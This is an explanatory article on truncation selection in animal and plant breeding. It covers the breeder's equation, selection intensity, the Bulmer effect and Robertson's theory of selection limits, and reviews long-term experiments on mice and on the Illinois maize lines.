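# Truncation selection: continued gains, plateaus and side effects

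## What truncation selection is and what one round of it achieves

Truncation selection is a breeding method in which the breeder measures one trait in every member of a population, ranks the members on it, and keeps only those above a cut-off as parents. Individuals below the cut-off leave no offspring, however close to it they are. Farmers use the method on livestock and crops, geneticists use it on flies and mice, and programmers use it in evolutionary algorithms, where the population is a set of candidate solutions to a problem. The breeder doesn't need to know which genes affect the trait. One round usually improves the trait, but biologists have long disagreed about whether it keeps improving after dozens of rounds or stops.

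For example, a farmer who wants heavier chickens might weigh 1,000 birds at eight weeks, half of them cocks and half hens, and find an average of 2,000 g with a standard deviation of 200 g. For simplicity, we assume the sexes weigh the same. She keeps the heaviest 50 cocks and the heaviest 50 hens, so her selected fraction, the share of measured individuals kept as parents, is 10%. If the weights follow a normal curve, these 100 birds average about 2,351 g. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole flock, here 351 g.

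Their chicks will average less than 2,351 g. Some of the chosen birds were heavy because they hatched early or got more than their share of the feed, and they cannot pass that extra weight on. The increase in the next generation is the response, R, and the first step in the theory is to calculate R from S.

### From chosen parents to their offspring

A bird's weight has an inherited part and an environmental part, and not all of the inherited part passes to its chicks. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which breaks up combinations of genes that work well only together. The part a parent transmits predictably is its breeding value, which *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines as the expected performance of its offspring. The variance of breeding values across the population is the additive genetic variance, and its share of the trait's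 total variance is the heritability, h².

Heritability is specific to a population and its environment, though Hill notes that similar traits tend to have similar values even across species. Values are highest for mature size and body shape, typically 50% or more, and lowest for fertility and other traits closely tied to survival. The heritability of body weight in meat chickens is usually about 25%, and we will assume that figure for the farmer's flock.

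The link between S and R is a short piece of algebra, set out in the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. Plot the weight of each chick against the average weight of its two parents and draw the best straight line through the points. If μ is the flock average and b the slope of the line, then

offspring = μ + b × (parental average − μ) + error.

When we average this over the selected parents only, the errors cancel, the term in brackets becomes S, and the offspring exceed μ by R. Therefore R = bS.

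It remains to find b. Weight is breeding value plus other influences, and if those influences are unrelated to breeding value, the covariance of weight with breeding value is just the additive genetic variance. Dividing by the total variance gives the slope for predicting a bird's breeding value from its weight, and that ratio is h². Since chicks on average equal the mean breeding value of their parents, b = h² as well, and

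R = h²S.

This is the breeder's equation, which the animal breeder Jay Lush popularised in 1937. For the flock, R = 0.25 × 351 g, or about 88 g. The next generation averages 2,088 g, and three quarters of the parents' apparent superiority is not passed on.

Breeders can also rearrange the equation, dividing the observed response by the selection differential to get a "realised" heritability. In one early round of the Illinois maize experiment, according to LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, the plants averaged 4.78% oil, the 24 chosen as parents averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. The response was therefore 0.32 percentage points and the selection differential 0.42, giving a realised heritability of about 0.76.

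Predicting the response from S alone requires a straight-line relation between parents and offspring. If the relation curves, as it can when one gene has a large effect, two groups of parents with the same average may have offspring with different averages. Selection itself also bends the line a little, because it shifts breeding values away from a normal distribution. For a single round of selection on a trait affected by many genes, the error is usually small.

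### How much a harsher cut buys

The selection differential depends on how severely the breeder culls and also on how variable the animals are. Keeping the top 10% of a very uniform flock yields a small S, since even the best birds are close to the average. To isolate the severity, breeders divide S by the standard deviation of the trait, σ. The result is the selection intensity, i = S/σ, and the breeder's equation becomes

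R = i h² σ.

For a normally distributed trait, i depends only on the selected fraction p, so a breeder can look it up before measuring any animals. It equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by p. The intensities in the table come from Walsh's *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023), except for the one in the last row, which comes from Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity*, part of a Dutch agricultural textbook. The other columns apply these intensities to the flock.

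| Selected fraction | Birds to weigh for 100 parents | Selection intensity (i) | Response in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0.80 | 40 g |
| 20% | 500 | 1.40 | 70 g |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.76 | 88 g |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.67 | 133 g |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 3.96 | 198 g |

Selection intensity rises slowly as the farmer keeps a smaller fraction of the birds. Going from the best half to the best tenth takes five times as many birds and more than doubles the response. Going from the best tenth to the best hundredth takes ten times as many and increases the response by about half. Increasing it by half again takes a further hundred times as many. The gains shrink because the normal curve has a thin tail, so once the farmer has discarded all but the extreme birds, the still more extreme ones are rare and only slightly heavier.

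Breeders can often put the effort to better use by improving accuracy, which they can do by measuring each animal several times or by measuring its relatives. Because h is the correlation between an animal's measured trait and its breeding value, the equation can also be written as R = i × h × σ_A, where σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values. Response is therefore intensity times accuracy times usable variation.

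With a fixed number of measurements, however, measuring each animal more often raises accuracy but lowers selection intensity (i), because fewer animals can be measured. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the example of a breeder who can make 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each lets the breeder select the top 10%, with i of about 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each means keeping half of them, and i drops to 0.79. For a trait in which only a fifth of the variation is stable from one measurement to the next, the chapter's formulas give repeated measurements 1.67 times the accuracy of single ones, but only three quarters of the response.

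### Fifty rounds on paper

If one round adds 88 g, fifty rounds should add fifty times as much, or 4.4 kg. In general, the mean moves by n × h² × S after n generations of constant selection (LibreTexts). The farmer's birds would then average 6.4 kg at eight weeks, which is 22 of the original standard deviations above the starting mean and far heavier than any bird in the founding flock.

This arithmetic is routine over short spans. Walsh asks students how many generations it takes to move a trait by five standard deviations if only the top 5% breed and the heritability is 0.25, and the answer is ten. Over fifty generations, the calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that nothing opposes the selection, the environment doesn't change, and the heritable variation stays constant.

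Natural selection can reduce the response to truncation selection if the most extreme animals are less fertile. In a worked example in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, five selected parents average 7 units above the population mean and heritability is 0.3, so the expected response is 2.1 units. But the most extreme parent leaves one offspring, while the two least extreme leave five each. Weighted by number of offspring, the parents average only 4.7 units above the mean, and the response is 1.41 units. Natural selection therefore removes about a third of the gain, although the breeder's cut-off is unchanged. The loss will be greater if the fertility penalty grows as the trait becomes more extreme.

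A bird with the genes to reach 6 kg will not do so on feed that supports only 3 kg. Better feed or a new disease can also shift the average weight without any genetic change, so careful experiments keep an unselected line alongside for comparison.

The assumption of constant variation is the most contested of the three. Any finite population loses variation by chance, because each parent passes on only a sample of its genes and some versions of a gene are left out. The population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variation this way every generation, where N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate.

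N can be far below the head count. With 50 cocks and 50 hens as parents, the farmer's N is about 100 at best. With 10 cocks and 90 hens it would be 36, because half the genes in the next generation would come from ten birds. Chance alone would then remove about half the variation in fifty generations, compared with 22% if N were 100. Hill puts the effective size of some modern cattle breeds at around 100, despite their very large numbers, because artificial insemination allows a single bull to sire calves all over the world.

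For any one gene, this process ends in fixation, when one version has replaced all the others. Selection favours fixation of the better version. But Robertson (1960) stressed in *A theory of limits in artificial selection* that in a small population chance may fix a worse version instead, and selection cannot then recover the better one.

### Very many genes of tiny effect

Selection should also use up variation, by making the favourable versions of genes common and the others rare. How fast this happens depends on how many genes affect the trait. In a simulated example from LibreTexts, the average individual carries 100 "up" versions out of a possible 200, and the selected parents average 108. That is a large shift in the trait, but the frequency of the typical "up" version rises only from 50% to 54%, and the variation those frequencies produce falls by less than 1%.

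The statistician R. A. Fisher took this reasoning to its extreme in 1918. His infinitesimal model assumes that infinitely many unlinked genes each have an infinitely small effect on the trait. Selection can then move the average a long way without exhausting the variation, because the frequency of each gene hardly changes. Hill calls the model practical but "biologically unrealistic". He also defends it because predictions based on it fit decades of gains in dairy cattle. He adds evidence from human height, where the roughly 50 genes found by 2010 accounted for only about 5% of the genetic variation, which suggests that a great many more genes have small effects.

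Even under this model, selection reduces the variation somewhat. A bird can clear the cut-off with excellent genes in some parts of the genome and mediocre ones in others, so among the survivors good versions of some genes tend to occur alongside poor versions of others, and their effects partly cancel. Michael Bulmer worked out the size of this loss, which geneticists call the Bulmer effect. Walsh presents Bulmer's equation as the counterpart of the breeder's equation for variance. With the farmer's numbers, it predicts that the response will settle after a few generations at about 76 g instead of 88 g. The response falls no further because mating reshuffles the genes and undoes half of the pattern each generation. If selection stops, the lost variation returns. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* reports a simulation that generated two possible offspring each time and kept the one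 with the higher trait value. Total genetic variation dropped at once, but the part that depends on gene frequencies hardly changed.

Continued gains depend on sexual reproduction reshuffling genes. Cloned offspring inherit a parent's whole genetic make-up, including any favourable combinations, so one round of selection among clones gains at least as much as one round among sexual animals with the same variation. After that, the sexual animals gain more, because selection soon reduces the clones to a few genotypes and only mutation can then supply new ones.

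### Other traits move too

The farmer selects on weight alone, but the genes that make birds heavy also affect other traits. The genetic correlation, r_A, is the correlation between individuals' breeding values for two traits. It arises when the same genes affect both traits, or when genes for one happen to be inherited with genes for the other. The second kind of association fades over the generations as mating reshuffles the genes. If r_A is not zero, selection on trait x will change trait y in the next generation by an amount called the correlated response, CR.

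To predict it, start from the direct response in x and multiply by the slope that relates breeding values for y to breeding values for x. After substitution, as Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, shows, this comes to

CR_y = i × h_x × h_y × r_A × σ_y,

where h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities and σ_y is the standard deviation of y. Suppose that leg strength, scored with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a heritability of 0.16 and a genetic correlation of −0.3 with weight. The 10% cut on weight then lowers the leg score by 1.76 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 10, or about one point per generation. Nobody would notice that in a year. Over fifty generations the same naive multiplication as before makes it more than five standard deviations.

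Selection on one trait changes another in the offspring only through the correlation between their breeding values, so the correlation a breeder sees among the birds can be a poor guide. Heavy birds may have strong legs because good feed improves both weight and legs. In that case, the chosen parents will have better legs than average, but their chicks, on equal feed, will have the same legs as before or worse ones.

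The formula also becomes less accurate as selection continues. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* (Bohren, Hill and Robertson, 1966) uses a computer model to examine why. It begins with an experiment by the geneticist Douglas Falconer, who selected mice for growth on a rich diet and on a poor one and treated growth on each diet as a separate trait. For the first four generations, the genetic correlation implied by the responses was nearly the same whichever diet he selected on, 0.67 and 0.65. Over generations 5 to 13, the two figures were 1.25 and −0.02. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the values measured at the start clearly no longer described the mice. In the model, the simplest cause was genes that raise one trait and lower the other. Selection on either trait changes the frequency of these genes, and so changes the correlation.

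### What "does it plateau?" can mean

People who ask whether truncation selection plateaus may have any of three things in mind, and the answers can differ for the same flock.

A plateau is a period in which selection continues but the average of the measured trait no longer changes, whatever the cause. Plateaus are visible in the records, although a few flat generations may be only noise.

A breeder may also want to know whether a trait that has stopped responding could change again. A selection limit is the level beyond which selection cannot take a population with the variation it has, and a plateau does not establish that a population has reached one. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits* describes quail selected for body weight that stopped responding around generation 25 and started again when the experimenters improved the diet, so the birds still had the genetic capacity to respond.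 Where feed is not the explanation, the breeder can select in the opposite direction. If the trait moves back, heritable variation remains, so a lack of it did not cause the halt. Further progress in the original direction is still not guaranteed, since the most extreme animals may be unable to breed.

Finally, they may care about something other than the measurement. The farmer weighs birds at eight weeks because it is quick and cheap, but she may want profit over the life of the flock. Weight is then a proxy, the quantity she measures and selects on, and profit is the target. The correlated-response formula applies, with the target as trait y. If the genetic correlation between the two falls to zero, the birds can keep getting heavier every year with no further gain in profit, and if it turns negative, each successful round of selection reduces her profit.

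Most of the biological dispute has been about the measured trait, and it has two main sides. One side argues that gains in a closed population must run out, because selection and chance together eventually fix every gene and leave no genetic variation to select on. Robertson put this argument in mathematical form, with a limit on total gain that rises with the effective population size.

Others argue that when very many genes affect a trait, variation is lost so slowly, and mutation replaces so much of it, that breeders can expect progress for as far ahead as they can plan. Hill (2016), in *Is Continued Genetic Improvement of Livestock Sustainable?*, concluded that farm animals have lost little of their variation and that current rates of gain can continue. Supporters can also point to the Illinois maize lines, where selection for high oil was still raising oil content after a hundred generations.

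## The case that gains must run out

Alan Robertson, a geneticist in Edinburgh, published his theory of limits in 1960. It uses the effects of selection and chance on each gene to predict how much a breeder can gain in total and roughly how long that takes.

### Chance and selection at one gene

Suppose a gene in the farmer's flock comes in two versions, and the better one makes up a share q of all the copies. Selection pushes q up by a small amount each generation. Chance also moves q up or down, with a variance of q(1 − q)/2N per generation. Eventually q reaches 0 or 1, which is called fixation.

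The outcome depends partly on the gene's selective advantage, s. This is the difference in relative breeding success between animals with two copies of the better version and animals with none. If animals with one copy fall exactly halfway, the gene is additive, and the chance that the better version reaches fixation is

u(q) = (1 − e^(−2Nsq)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Motoo Kimura derived this formula in 1957, and Robertson applied it to breeding. Hill and Rasbash report in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* (1986) that it works well for truncation selection even when the population is very small. As s approaches zero, the chance of taking over approaches q, so a version with no advantage that makes up 10% of the copies has a 10% chance. Otherwise the chance depends on q and the product Ns, so doubling the population raises a gene's chance as much as doubling its advantage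 does.

Breeders select on weight, and J. B. S. Haldane had worked out in 1931 how to calculate *s* from that. If two copies of a gene's better version make a bird *a* grams heavier than two copies of the other version, then *s* = *i* × *a*/σ. In the farmer's flock, where the selection intensity *i* is 1.76 and the standard deviation σ is 200 g, a gene worth 20 g has an *s* of 0.176. The table applies the formula to that gene and to one worth 2 g.

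| Effect of the gene | Starting frequency | Chance of fixation, N = 20 | Chance of fixation, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 20 g | 10% | 51% | 97% |
| 2 g | 50% | 59% | 85% |
| 2 g | 10% | 13% | 31% |

With an effective population size of 20, the farmer loses the rarer 20 g gene about half the time, even though she selects for weight in every generation. She keeps the common 2 g gene only slightly more than half the time.

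Because s is proportional to i, the expected limit for a given starting population depends only on N × i. Robertson points out that breeders can change this product mainly through N, since i lies between 1 and 2 in most efficient programmes. For a fixed number of measured animals, the product is greatest when breeders keep half of them.

Rare versions of a gene are most likely to be lost at the beginning. Robertson calculated the effect of reducing a population to a single pair of parents for one generation and then expanding it again. The greatest advance that selection could still achieve falls to 60% of its original value for a version that starts at 50%, and to 14% for one that starts at 5%, because the pair's four copies of the gene will usually not include the rare version. Two more generations of single pairs only halve what remains, since a rare version that survives the first pair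 has a frequency of at least 25%. A breeder who founds a line from a handful of animals may therefore lose much of its potential before selection starts.

### The total is about 2N times the first gain

Robertson also added up the effects of all the genes. If selection on each gene is weak and all the genes are additive, the total gain is 2N times the gain in the first generation. He credits this result to E. R. Dempster (1955). Lecture notes from ICTS (2024), a research centre in India, give a short derivation.

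The breeder's equation makes the response proportional to the additive genetic variance, as long as the selection intensity and the total variation stay the same. When selection on each gene is weak, gene frequencies change mostly by chance, so the additive variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation and hardly at all for other reasons. If the first gain is R₁, the second is R₁(1 − 1/2N), the third is R₁(1 − 1/2N)², and the total is

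R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …].

The bracket holds a geometric series, in which each term is r times the one before, and it adds up to 1/(1 − r). Here 1 − r is 1/(2N), so the bracket comes to 2N and the total gain is 2N × R₁.

A population approaches this total more and more slowly without quite reaching it, so Robertson calculated how long it takes to get halfway. After t generations, the remaining variance is about e^(−t/2N) of the original. Half the gain is complete when half the variance remains, which takes 2N × ln 2, or about 1.4N, generations.

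Suppose the farmer has room for only 200 birds and keeps the best 10 cocks and the best 10 hens. She still selects 10%, so her first gain is still about 88 g, but N is now 20 at best. The variation falls by a fortieth each generation, and the gains are 88 g, 85.8 g, 83.7 g and so on. They add up to 40 × 88 g, or about 3.5 kg, which would take the average bird from 2 kg to 5.5 kg. Half of that gain comes in the first 28 generations. After fifty generations the birds have gained 2.5 kg, compared with 4.4 kg if the gains had stayed constant.

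With her original 100 parents, the same calculation gives 3.9 kg after fifty generations, so she would see only a modest slowdown in that time. It also gives an eventual gain of 17.6 kg, which is not believable for a chicken. The assumption of weak selection on each gene fails long before the flock gains that much.

A simulation of soybean breeding in *Strategies to Assure Optimal Trade-Offs Among Competing Objectives for the Genetic Improvement* illustrates how small populations lower the limit to selection. When breeders managed the plants as one population, the limit was 58% of the founders' maximum potential, and getting halfway to it took 9.6 cycles on average. Selecting within isolated families shortened the time to the halfway point to 2.4 cycles but lowered the limit to 16.5%.

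### Where the rule breaks down

The rule overestimates the total gain when genes have large effects. Suppose the heritable variation in the farmer's flock comes from 200 genes, each worth 20 g and each with two equally common versions. These figures reproduce the first gain of 88 g. But a bird with two copies of every better version would be only 2 kg above the founding average, so the flock cannot gain the 3.5 kg that the rule predicts. With N = 20, the fixation formula gives a total of about 1.9 kg. If the same variation came from 2,000 genes worth 6.3 g each, the total would be about 3.2 kg, much closer to the rule's prediction.

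The farmer could not distinguish these two flocks by their first response. Robertson therefore concluded that no one can predict the highest possible limit from the initial genetic variance. A larger population raises the limit only while it saves genes that chance would otherwise remove. Hill and Rasbash work through a typical case with 200 genes of unequal effect, equally common versions and a heritability of 0.36. Once N is 50 or more, selection eventually fixes essentially all the useful versions, and the gain ends at about eight standard deviations. But if many useful versions start out rare, as they tend to when they arose by mutation, a larger population always raises the limit.

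The rule underestimates the eventual gain from rare recessive versions. A recessive version affects only animals with two copies, so at a frequency of 10% it affects 1% of animals and contributes almost nothing to the first gain. By Robertson's formula, its eventual contribution under weak selection is 2N × (1 + q)/(3q) times its first contribution, where q is its starting frequency. With q = 10% and N = 20, the multiple is 147 instead of 40. The half-life also lengthens, to as much as 2.1N generations. Under stronger selection, rare additive versions also contribute more than the rule predicts, up to twice as much, because the variation they cause grows as they become more common.

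Robertson listed further weaknesses in his theory. It assumes that genes are inherited independently, although neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Selection also reduces N below the number of parents, because the best parents produce more than their share of the individuals selected in the next generation. Natural selection may oppose the breeder's selection, and the theory leaves out new mutation. He thought it was more useful for designing and interpreting experiments than for exact prediction. Still, it has been a reasonably good guide to the size of the gain. In the experiments compiled in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, the gain after fifty generations was usually just below his prediction.

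### An early slowdown that is not a limit

Response to selection often weakens within two or three generations, even in a population so large that chance hardly matters. Much of this decline may be due to the Bulmer effect, the temporary loss of variation that selection itself causes, though a breeder could easily mistake it for the approach of a limit.

Dekkers's *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance* gives an example with an additive variance of 100, a heritability of 0.5 and a selected fraction of 5%. The chosen parents all exceed the same high cut-off, so they are more alike than the population they came from, and the variance of their breeding values is only about 57. An offspring's breeding value is the average of its parents' values plus a random deviation, because each parent passes on a random half of its genes. Averaging two parents halves the variance to 28, and the random deviations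 add 50, the same as before selection, so the offspring have a variance of 78.

A second round of selection lowers the variance to 74, and it then settles at 73. The gain per generation falls from 14.6 units to 12.1 and then settles at 11.5. Neither falls further because the random deviations add the same 50 to the variance every generation. When selection stops, the variance recovers to 87, 93 and 97 over the next three generations.

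Bulmer's equation covers the general case. If d is the change in genetic variance due to this effect and ΔV is the change in the trait's variance when the breeder discards the animals below the cut-off, then

next d = ½d + ½h⁴ΔV.

The first term is the half of the old loss that survives mating, and the second is the new loss from the latest round of selection. ΔV is negative, so d is too. Bulmer's *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* (1974) extended the calculation to genes on the same chromosome, which mating separates more slowly. With a heritability of 0.5 and the top 20% as parents, an additive variance of 50 falls to about 37 under his equations in a species with many chromosomes. In fruit flies, which have few chromosomes, it could fall to about 23.

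In a small population, the contribution of the random deviations to the variance falls below 50. As the parents become more inbred, their two copies of each gene are more often identical, and when they are, it makes no difference which copy is passed on. Dekkers reduces this part of the variance by a proportion equal to the parents' inbreeding. Chance therefore reduces the source of variation that limits the Bulmer effect, and the loss remains when selection stops. The Bulmer effect also makes 2N times the first gain an overestimate of the total. The farmer's response settles at about 76 g, so with N = 20 her total would be closer to 3.0 kg than 3.5 kg.

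### Mice that stopped responding

By the 1960s, geneticists had enough long experiments to compare with the theory. Douglas Falconer reviewed results from mice and fruit flies in 1960 and suggested that the response to selection would usually last 20 to 30 generations. When it stopped, lines selected in opposite directions would be 15 to 30 additive genetic standard deviations apart.

In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, Roberts (1966) examined seven mouse lines from the Edinburgh laboratory, four selected for large size and three for small. Experimenters selected on either weight at six weeks or growth between three and six weeks. They compared each mouse with its litter-mates, so that mothers with more milk would not distort the results, and kept about a third. The large lines levelled off at around 30 g and the small ones at around 12 g, after ten to thirty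 generations. The table omits two of the seven lines because they came from stocks with a long history of earlier selection.

| Line | Generations to the limit | Mean weight at the limit | Total change, in standard deviations | N | Observed half-life (generations) | 1.4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, from crossed inbred lines | 22 | 28 g | 3.4 | 14.5 | 8 | 20 |
| Small, from crossed inbred lines | 26 | 11 g | 5.6 | 14.6 | 9 | 20 |
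| Large, from a mixed stock | 11 | 29 g | 2.0 | 15.8 | 4 | 22 |
| Large, from a mixed stock on a poor diet | 17 | 32 g | 3.3 | 16.8 | 7 | 24 |
| Small, from a mixed stock | 17 | 14 g | 4.5 | 18.8 | 10 | 26 |

Every line made half its total gain in less than half the time that the weak-selection formula allows. Robertson had found, in calculations for very small populations, that the half-life shortens as selection on each gene gets stronger. He suggested that a half-life well below N generations means that selection has fixed most of the favourable versions. Roberts therefore ruled out chance losses as the main cause of the limits. He estimated that at most about twenty genes had produced the response in each line, each with an effect of between half and one standard deviation. On this reading, the mice resemble the flock with few genes of large effect, and their gains stopped because selection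 had already fixed most of the favourable versions.

That interpretation assumes that the lines stopped improving because they had run out of useful variation. If something else had stopped them early, their half-lives would also have been short. Roberts acknowledged that the good fit did not rule out other explanations, although he considered exhausted variation the simplest one.

The limits were also less definite than single numbers make them seem. Roberts estimated them by eye from fluctuating averages. One of the previously selected large lines lost 16 g in five generations, possibly because of an infection, even though selection for large size continued, and it never fully recovered. The second part of *The limits to artificial selection for body-weight in the mouse* (1966) reports that another large line stayed near 32 g for a further twelve generations, then jumped to 35 g between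 generations 43 and 44 and remained there for the next ten.

A much larger experiment produced a longer plateau. H. D. Goodale began selecting mice for weight at 60 days in 1930, hoping to breed them bigger than rats. Wilson, Goodale and colleagues (1971), in *Long Term Selection for Body Weight in Mice*, analysed all 84 generations, comprising 54,535 animals descended from at most 16 founders. Goodale considered the records of relatives and offspring as well as each animal's own weight, so this was not pure truncation selection. Average weight rose from 25 g to 43 g by generation 35, a gain of about seven standard deviations, but showed no lasting increase over the remaining 49 generations.

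The realised heritability fell from 0.32 in the first ten generations to 0.19, 0.10 and 0.03 in the next three blocks of ten. The first figure may be too high because laboratory conditions were improving. The inbreeding rate that Wilson and colleagues report gives an N of about 110. Under the weak-selection formula, getting halfway could then take about 155 generations, but the mice took about 17. Again, chance losses during the experiment can't be the main reason for the plateau, although the small number of founders may well have lowered the limit from the start.

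However, offspring still resembled their parents closely enough during much of the plateau to suggest a heritability of about 20%. Wilson and colleagues concluded that these estimates were probably biased and that no variation for greater weight was left.

Eisen's mice fit the theory less well. In *Long-term selection response for 12-day litter weight in mice* (1972), Eisen selected two replicate lines for the weight of the litter at 12 days of age. Both seemed to reach a limit at about generation 17, after gains of 5.1 g and 5.8 g, or only 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations. The estimated half-lives of the response were 4.5 and 8.6 generations. When Eisen reversed the direction of selection, the lines responded at once, so they still had heritable variation. Fertility had not declined, which counted against natural selection as the explanation for the limit.

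Eisen proposed that two sets of genetic effects on the trait conflict. A litter's weight at 12 days depends on the pups' own capacity to grow and on how well their mother feeds them. After many generations of selection, the genes that still vary may be mostly those that improve one and harm the other, so selecting for litter weight achieves nothing. The experiment is good evidence that gains can stop early, but it doesn't support the claim that they stop because variation has run out.

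Poultry breeders were worried about egg production at about the same time. In *Selection plateaux in poultry*, Clayton judged that any remaining gains were too small to notice.

In a later experiment, mice selected for carcass protein exceeded the limit that had been calculated for them. Bünger, Renne and colleagues (1998) reported that 70 generations of selection had raised the protein content from 2.9 g to 5.2 g, while realised heritability had fallen from 0.56 to 0.03. They calculated that the line had reached 97% of its theoretical limit, which implies a ceiling of about 5.4 g. After 138 generations, however, the protein content was 7.8 g, according to *Phenotype Selection Reveals Coevolution of Muscle Glycogen and Protein*. That paper gives a higher starting value, 3.4 g, so the two sets of measurements may not be fully comparable. Even from that higher value, the protein content had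 more than doubled, whereas the calculated limit allowed a rise of about 85%.

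## The case that gains continue for a hundred generations

The carcass-protein mice are one of several populations that changed more than theory seemed to allow. By the early 2000s, a few selection experiments had run for about a hundred generations, and livestock breeders had half a century of records. In *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (2008), Hill used both to argue that breeders should expect continued rapid change, because variation "will not run out".

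He first reviewed records of farm animals and found that most were still improving fast. He then turned to experimental lines that had kept responding to selection for about a hundred generations, even though researchers had selected them less intensely than commercial breeders can, and usually from smaller populations. To explain both findings, he proposed that new mutations replace much of the variation that selection and chance remove. Hill reached the same conclusion about livestock in 2016.

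Robertson's theory of limits predicts a very long response in a large population, so continued gains do not always count against it. With an effective population size (N) of 100, a line could take about 140 generations to get halfway to its limit. An experiment tests the theory only if N is small or the run is very long. The Illinois maize experiment has both a small N and a very long run.

### Illinois maize since 1896

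In 1896 a dean at the University of Illinois suggested that Cyril Hopkins, a young chemist, test whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. More protein and oil would make better feed, and millers might want starchy kernels with less of both. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) describes how Hopkins analysed 163 ears of the variety Burr's White. He founded high protein and high oil lines from the 24 ears richest in each substance, and low lines from the 12 poorest in each. According to *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004), this is the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants.

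The researchers select whole ears. For most of the experiment they have analysed 60 ears from each line every season and kept the 12 most extreme (20%), a selection intensity of 1.4. In the first 28 generations they analysed up to 120 ears and kept about the same share. They used to grind up some kernels from each ear for analysis and plant others, but a near-infrared scanner now lets them plant the same kernels they measure. They now pollinate by hand and use each plant only once, as a mother or as a father. In the early decades they relied on wind pollination, so close relatives often mated and some plants fertilised themselves.

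Few of the founders left descendants. By generation 17, each of the four lines traced back to a single ear, and so to one mother plant and the plants that pollinated her. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 by generation 70. Chance alone should therefore have removed more than 80% of the original heritable variation. That loss corresponds to an average effective population size of at most 22.

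The table tracks the four lines. The starting values come from Smith's *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (1908), and the generation 50 values come from Leng and Woodworth's *Illinois chemical strains*.

| Line | Burr's White, 1896 | Generation 10 | Generation 50 | Last reported level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.70% | 7.37% | 15.36% | 20.6% (2010) |
| Low oil | 4.70% | 2.66% | 1.01% | too little to detect |
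| High protein | 10.92% | 14.26% | 19.45% | about 30% (2017) |
| Low protein | 10.92% | 8.64% | 4.91% | about 5% |

By generation 61, the two oil lines were 34 of the original standard deviations apart and the two protein lines were 19 apart. In 2000, the high oil line averaged 21.8% oil, about 41 of those standard deviations above Burr's White. The high protein line has gained about 18. Goodale's mice stopped gaining after about seven standard deviations.

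Robertson's rule predicts a total gain of 2N times the first generation's gain, or about 44 times for these lines. The high oil line gained 0.22 percentage points a generation at first, so the rule predicts a total gain of roughly 10 points and a ceiling near 15%, but the line gained 17 points. The high protein line gained about 0.33 points a generation at first, which implies a ceiling of about 26%, not far below the level it has reached. Robertson knew that his rule can underestimate the total gain by up to half when favourable versions of genes start out rare. Dudley's estimates suggest that they did start out rare, making up about a fifth of the copies for oil and a quarter for protein, so Robertson's theory can account for both gains.

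The timing is harder to explain with this rule. Under the rule, gains should have shrunk to a sixth of their starting rate by generation 80. But the high oil line still gained 0.16 points a generation between generations 59 and 100, nearly three quarters of its early rate.

The gain stayed steady even though realised heritability, the share of the parents' superiority that appeared in their offspring, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Gains continued at this rate because the ears had become much more variable. The breeder's equation implies that the chosen ears exceeded the line's average by only about 0.4 points of oil at first, and by about 2 points later.

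### Floors and reversals

Neither low line made any progress after generation 76. The low oil kernels eventually contained less oil than the researchers' method could detect, and kernels from both low lines germinated poorly. Oil content cannot fall below zero, and Hill suggests that 5% protein is near the minimum for a viable seed. Such limits prevent further progress whether or not any heritable variation remains.

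To find out whether variation remained, the researchers split off part of each line after generation 48 and began selecting in the opposite direction. Protein in the reversed high protein line fell so fast that after 12 generations the protein levels of its ears no longer overlapped with those of the original line. After 31 generations, it had nearly as little protein as the low protein line. The reversed low protein line has gained about 0.18 points a generation for 66 generations, the same pace as the high protein line between 1896 and 1977. The researchers reversed the high oil line twice, selecting for less oil for seven generations and then for more again. This branch was still responding at the experiment's hundredth generation.

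The researchers tried another reversal in the 1990s, when they ended the low protein line after 93 cycles and began selecting its descendants for higher protein. Protein did not rise for 16 cycles. It then jumped in a single year, but Heller concludes that someone had probably mixed in seed or pollen from another line. The low protein line apparently had plenty of usable variation at generation 48 but little or none some 45 generations later, much as Robertson would expect of so small a population.

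### Forecasts that failed

In *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, Leng (1961) checked three earlier sets of predictions for the Illinois lines. After 10 generations, Edward East fitted curves to the results and concluded that all four lines would soon level off, but three did not. After 28 generations, F. L. Winter extended the recent trends and was wrong about at least two lines. After 50 generations, C. M. Woodworth and colleagues did the same and were wrong about all four. In total, at least 9 of the 12 predictions failed. The table compares the last set with the results ten generations later.

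| Line | Predicted for generation 60 | Actual average, generations 59–61 |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 19.50% | 22.84% |
| Low protein | 4.45% | 4.96% |
| High oil | 16.10% | 14.83% |
| Low oil | 1.00% | 0.77% |

The high protein line produced the largest error. Its protein content stopped rising at about generation 38 and had, if anything, fallen slightly by generation 50. Anyone who ended the experiment then would have reported a plateau at 19.5%, but the line gained more than three percentage points over the next ten generations.

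Fertiliser may explain part of this recovery. The researchers started adding nitrogen in generation 53, and Dudley reports that the gain per generation then rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so on poor soil a plant with better genes for protein may not have made more of it.

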